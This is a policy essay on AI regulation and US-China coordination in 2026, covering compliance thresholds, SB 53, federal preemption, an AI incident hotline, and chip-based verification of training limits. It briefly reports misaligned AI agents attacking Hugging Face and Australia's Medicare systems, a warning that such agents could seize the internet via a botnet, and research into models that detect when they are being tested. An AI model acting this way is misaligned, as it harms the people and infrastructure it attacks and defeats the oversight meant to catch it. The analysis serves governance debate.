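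The arithmetic partly supports him. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. But California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, and Anthropic's proposal has similar thresholds. A firm that adapts a small model for its own accounts department would normally be well below them.

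The cost of testing could still discourage a growing company. Khan compares the testing requirement to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches when it begins developing frontier models. A government could ease the burden by paying for a company's first evaluations or phasing in its legal duties over two years.

Exempting small developers creates the opposite problem. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A revenue threshold would exempt a developer with little revenue from the strictest rules, even if it published a model capable enough to help an attacker. The EU avoids this by basing its rules on the model rather than the company's revenue. That covers more of the weakest links but places a heavier burden on small developers, which Sacks objects to.

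Carney's (2026) *Washington Examiner* column, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that large companies don't need to capture these rules because they are writing them. Anthropic and OpenAI did each publish a federal plan in June, within about a week of each other. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted at the time that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

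In California, however, lawmakers weakened SB 53 under pressure from technology companies, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. According to the legislative analysis, the changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and let companies keep their assessments of internal models from the public. A company that wanted to use the law against smaller rivals would have had little reason to ask for lower penalties. Anthropic, which supported the law, may still have wanted rules that suit it, but the lobbying that succeeded mostly protected companies from the state.

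Companies can also influence regulation through the technical details. CAISI would develop its tests with help from the companies, because they have most of the expertise. Whoever designs the test for self-improving AI largely decides which models count as dangerous, regardless of the law's wording. Khan suggests publishing the methods, having outsiders check them and leaving the final wording to officials. People will still move between the companies and policy work. By the time Carnegie published its report on SB 53, one of its writers had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

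### How slow the law is

By early December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, Congress had passed no new law in response. Democrats will control both houses from January, but President Trump can veto their bills. In interviews with Stanton, Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected a veto, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might now support safety legislation. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, presents the veto as a chance to pass lighter rules that both sides can accept.

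Even after a law passes, it may take years to work. Khan bases this warning on a 2022 act that requires companies to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, American officials still had not settled which attacks the act covers.

States have been quicker. A California senator introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, the governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect at the start of 2026. That is fast for a legislature, but closed models made large advances in the meantime. Lawmakers can also leave technical details to an agency. SB 53 requires a state department to review every year whether the definition of a frontier model is out of date, although changing the definition would take a new law.

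A federal law could undo some of this progress. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the main ideas in the state laws and then override those laws, so that developers face one set of rules. Companies would then not have to report the same incident to three states on three timetables. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Anthropic supports overriding state laws only where the federal rules are at least as strong.

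Khan is more concerned about the order in which Congress acts. Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests and train its assessors. If Congress canceled the state laws first, developers would have no working state or federal rules.

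## Coordination between countries

Even a strong American law would not bind the Chinese company Z.AI, whose models anyone in the United States can download. Some AI harms cross borders this way no matter how well a country regulates its own developers.

Open-weight models cross borders most easily, because publishing one makes it available in every country at once. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) therefore treats misuse of these models as a problem that all countries share an interest in managing.

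Cyberattacks also cross borders, and the attacker may not be a person, as in Australia's Medicare breach. In September 2026, Amodei warned about agents as badly misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of them could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

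A pathogen made with an AI model's help could spread from any country to the rest. A race between states is a different problem, because each government may hurry out of fear of what the other would do with a lead.

### How many countries have to act

| Task | Who has to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep dangerous open-weight models from being published | Every country with a capable developer | One published copy serves attackers everywhere |
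| Screen DNA orders | Every country with suppliers | A blocked customer can order abroad |
| Repair widely used software | A few countries and companies | A patch works anywhere, though users still have to install it |
| Develop vaccines and safety methods | One country may be enough | Others can copy the result |
| Slow a race between states | The leading states, now the United States and China | A distant follower does not set the pace |

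Only the first two are weakest-link problems, which every capable country must cooperate to solve. International agreements get harder to make work as more countries join, because each added country might break its promise.

Almost all frontier developers are in the United States and China, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of the danger from the strongest models. It would cover less as training gets cheaper and other countries catch up.

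### What an agreement needs

The countries first have to agree on a limit, which could be narrow. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* describes proposals to put nuclear systems off limits and to require human control over major cyberattacks. Presidents Biden and Xi set a precedent in 2024 when they agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

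A limit on the pace of AI development would be much broader. Governments could cap the computing power used to develop a model, which inspectors can measure, though it is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. They could instead cap the model's capabilities, which are more closely tied to danger but harder to measure. Lifland and colleagues think their proposed US rules on how companies divide their computing power could also work internationally, with some changes.

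Each side also needs a way to discover cheating in time to respond. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and both countries agree to develop AI at half their normal speed. If China secretly continues at full speed, it gains half a month on the United States every month, so American inspectors have up to 12 months to notice before China catches up. Under a complete pause, they would have up to six. American cheating would put China further behind from the first day, so China has at least as much reason to want quick and reliable inspections.

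If one country cheats, the others could speed up again, as in the two-company race model, or cut off the cheater's supply of chips. A small breach probably calls for something milder, such as extra inspections, since ending the agreement over a late report would restart the race.

Finally, the United States and China each need a reason to join an agreement. Both would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, but that may not persuade a government that doubts the danger or expects to win the AI race. The United States could offer China more advanced chips, but these would also make cheating easier. Offering safety methods or help with cyber defence would be less risky, but China might not consider that enough.

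Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, doubts that the United States or China would currently accept an enforceable agreement. The United States can already regulate its own companies, so it has little reason to let an international body limit them. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods.

### Checking chips and data centers

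Inspectors may be able to learn a lot without seeing the weights, because training a frontier model takes a lot of equipment. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would take about 32,000 chips three months if each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 from 2022 can do. With cooling, the chips would use around 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes. A site that size needs a large power connection, and satellites can often see its buildings and cooling equipment.

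A verification system would probably have three steps:

1. Chip makers record who buys each advanced chip. Only a few companies can make them, so there are few factories to watch.
2. Inspectors visit data centers and check that the chips are where the records say.
3. Inspectors check what the chips are doing. A developer could save copies of its model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data. Inspectors would then repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the training and see whether they get the same result.

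The third step is the least developed. Repeating the training exactly is difficult because chips can produce slightly different results each time. Inspectors would also have to distinguish forbidden training from running models for customers. This is getting harder because developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks, which uses chips in much the same way as answering users does.

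Inspectors could protect secrets by running their checks on sealed computers inside the developer's data center and taking away only the result. Both governments would have to trust those computers, but each would suspect the other of tampering with them. Rival governments have not yet used such a system to enforce a limit on AI.

The first two steps have gaps too. Smugglers have moved advanced chips to China despite American export controls, and neither country has a complete record of the chips already sold. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If that number fell by two thirds each year, a developer could train the same model with about 1,200 chips after three years. These would use less than two megawatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

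Inspection is therefore much better at detecting a huge new training run than a small one that reproduces last year's best model. It might be enough to slow a race between two states, but it would not stop dangerous older capabilities from spreading.

### The hotline and the dialogue

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost the same, but the American one calls AI "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side has made clear which incidents would count or what it would tell the other.

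In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the hotline, he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

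People often suggest the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, as a model for communication between countries about AI. Its American and Russian offices exchange standard messages about arms control around the clock. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) explains why something similar could help with AI. If an American company's agent broke into Chinese power stations, or into computers connected to nuclear command, China might take it for a deliberate attack. American policy since 2022 has suggested that the United States might answer some severe non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons. By quickly explaining what had happened, the United States could prevent a disastrous mistake.

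Al-Sayed also notes that a government knows about its own missiles, but private companies build frontier AI. Officials learned of several recent break-ins only because the companies reported them. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If it took as long to tell the US government about a break-in in China, US officials could not use the hotline to warn China for almost three months. The hotline therefore depends on national laws that make companies report quickly.

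The hotline was not yet working on 18 November. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the next day, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Gilad Abiri proposes in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a useful step beyond reporting incidents, since both countries could require similar tests without inspecting each other's data centers.

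### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

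These rules would do little about the Chinese open-weight models that attackers can already download. They could affect later models, because a licensing office might ask for safety tests before a company publishes a dangerous one. The simplified process suggests that China does not plan to be strict, and it has good commercial reasons not to be, since free models help Chinese companies attract users around the world.

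### The United Nations and shared research

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every government a place to discuss it. Neither can order a country to do anything. Chatham House says the UN usually works by consensus, so its agreements tend to include only what the least willing country will accept.

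A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China wants the UN to have the central role in AI governance (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). The Trump administration has criticised what it calls "globalist governance", so the UN is unlikely to host a binding agreement soon. The panel could still help governments reach one by giving them an account of the risks that neither Washington nor Beijing wrote.

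Researchers have found it easier to agree than governments have. The 2026 Singapore Consensus has contributors from American developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Its priorities include better tests for models that can tell when someone is testing them, and joint reporting of serious cyber incidents. Bengio and colleagues argue that countries can share much of this research while giving up little or no competitive advantage.

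The agreement covers research, not policy. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that better methods will not help enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

### Slowing down without China

Three groups disagree about how much the United States can slow down before China joins it. Amodei wants democratic countries to coordinate the pace of their own companies without losing the American lead. In November he welcomed the hotline and again called for talking with China about safety while keeping export controls on chips.

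Lifland thinks safety needs many years of slower development, and that the United States therefore probably needs a deal with China. He favours an immediate pause, which he hopes would also show China that the United States is serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States restart development, go as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

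The Trump administration, by contrast, has cited the need to outpace China as a reason for very light regulation. On this view, any slowdown reduces the US lead.

The size of the lead puts a limit on all three plans. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the skill. If the United States slows down alone, the delay it can gain before China draws level is

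*delay = L × (1 − u) / (c − u)*

where *L* is the lead in months, and *u* and *c* are American and Chinese speed as fractions of normal. The table assumes a six-month lead and an American slowdown to half speed.

| China's speed | Time until China draws level | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 80% | 20 months | 10 months |
| 60% | 5 years | 2.5 years |

If China continues at full speed, the United States can delay AI development by no more than its lead over China. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. With a six-month lead, gaining one year would require China to slow to 75% of its normal speed, and gaining two would require it to slow to about 63%.

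China's AI progress might slow somewhat even if China doesn't agree to slow down. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies learn from American models' answers and could steal American methods, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. Export controls may also hold China back by limiting its access to chips. But according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators expect further controls to push China towards making its own chips. If it succeeds, the United States will have less control over Chinese progress and find it harder to count China's chips.

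Based on these figures, Amodei's plan seems able to gain months on its own, but it needs some luck or Chinese cooperation to gain years. The first part is easy to check because evaluators would work inside American companies. If Lifland is right that safety needs many years, his conclusion that the United States needs a deal follows almost directly. But a deal depends on inspecting Chinese data centers, which is the hardest kind of checking. A complete pause would also use up a six-month lead in six months, and most arms control treaties take longer than that to negotiate.

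The administration's plan needs no inspections. The administration is right that a long slowdown by the United States alone would lose the lead, but a short delay would not. An extra six weeks for every American developer would use a quarter of a six-month lead. Racing also does nothing to make the winner's system safe, so the case for it is stronger if losing to China is the greater danger than if either country could lose control of what it builds.

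### Agreement after a crisis

Chatham House thinks rapid progress may become possible only after inaction has done obvious harm. It cites the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to international safety norms and duties to share information, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter capital requirements for banks. Experts had long understood both risks, but governments acted only after something failed.

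An AI incident, like the Chernobyl accident, can affect other countries before the country responsible discloses it. Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted that there had been an accident. Within five months of the accident, countries had adopted a convention that obliges them to warn each other of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders.

A crisis does not always lead countries to cooperate so well. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and the United States stayed out of it. Countries can also reach agreements without a disaster. Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. The American and Chinese presidents agreed on an AI hotline after a summer of break-ins in which nobody died.

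Near misses may therefore be enough to get countries to agree to a hotline, which requires them to give up very little. A limit on AI development would require each country to give up much more, and it may take a worse shock before they agree to one. Waiting for that shock is dangerous with AI, because the shock could itself be the catastrophe the agreement was supposed to prevent, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control.

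Chatham House accepts that crises often produce bad rules, and thinks the quality of the rules depends heavily on preparation. Governments could decide now which AI incidents call for the hotline and practise using it. They could also test inspection methods on a few of their own data centers, so that negotiators know what works before they have to draft a treaty in a hurry.
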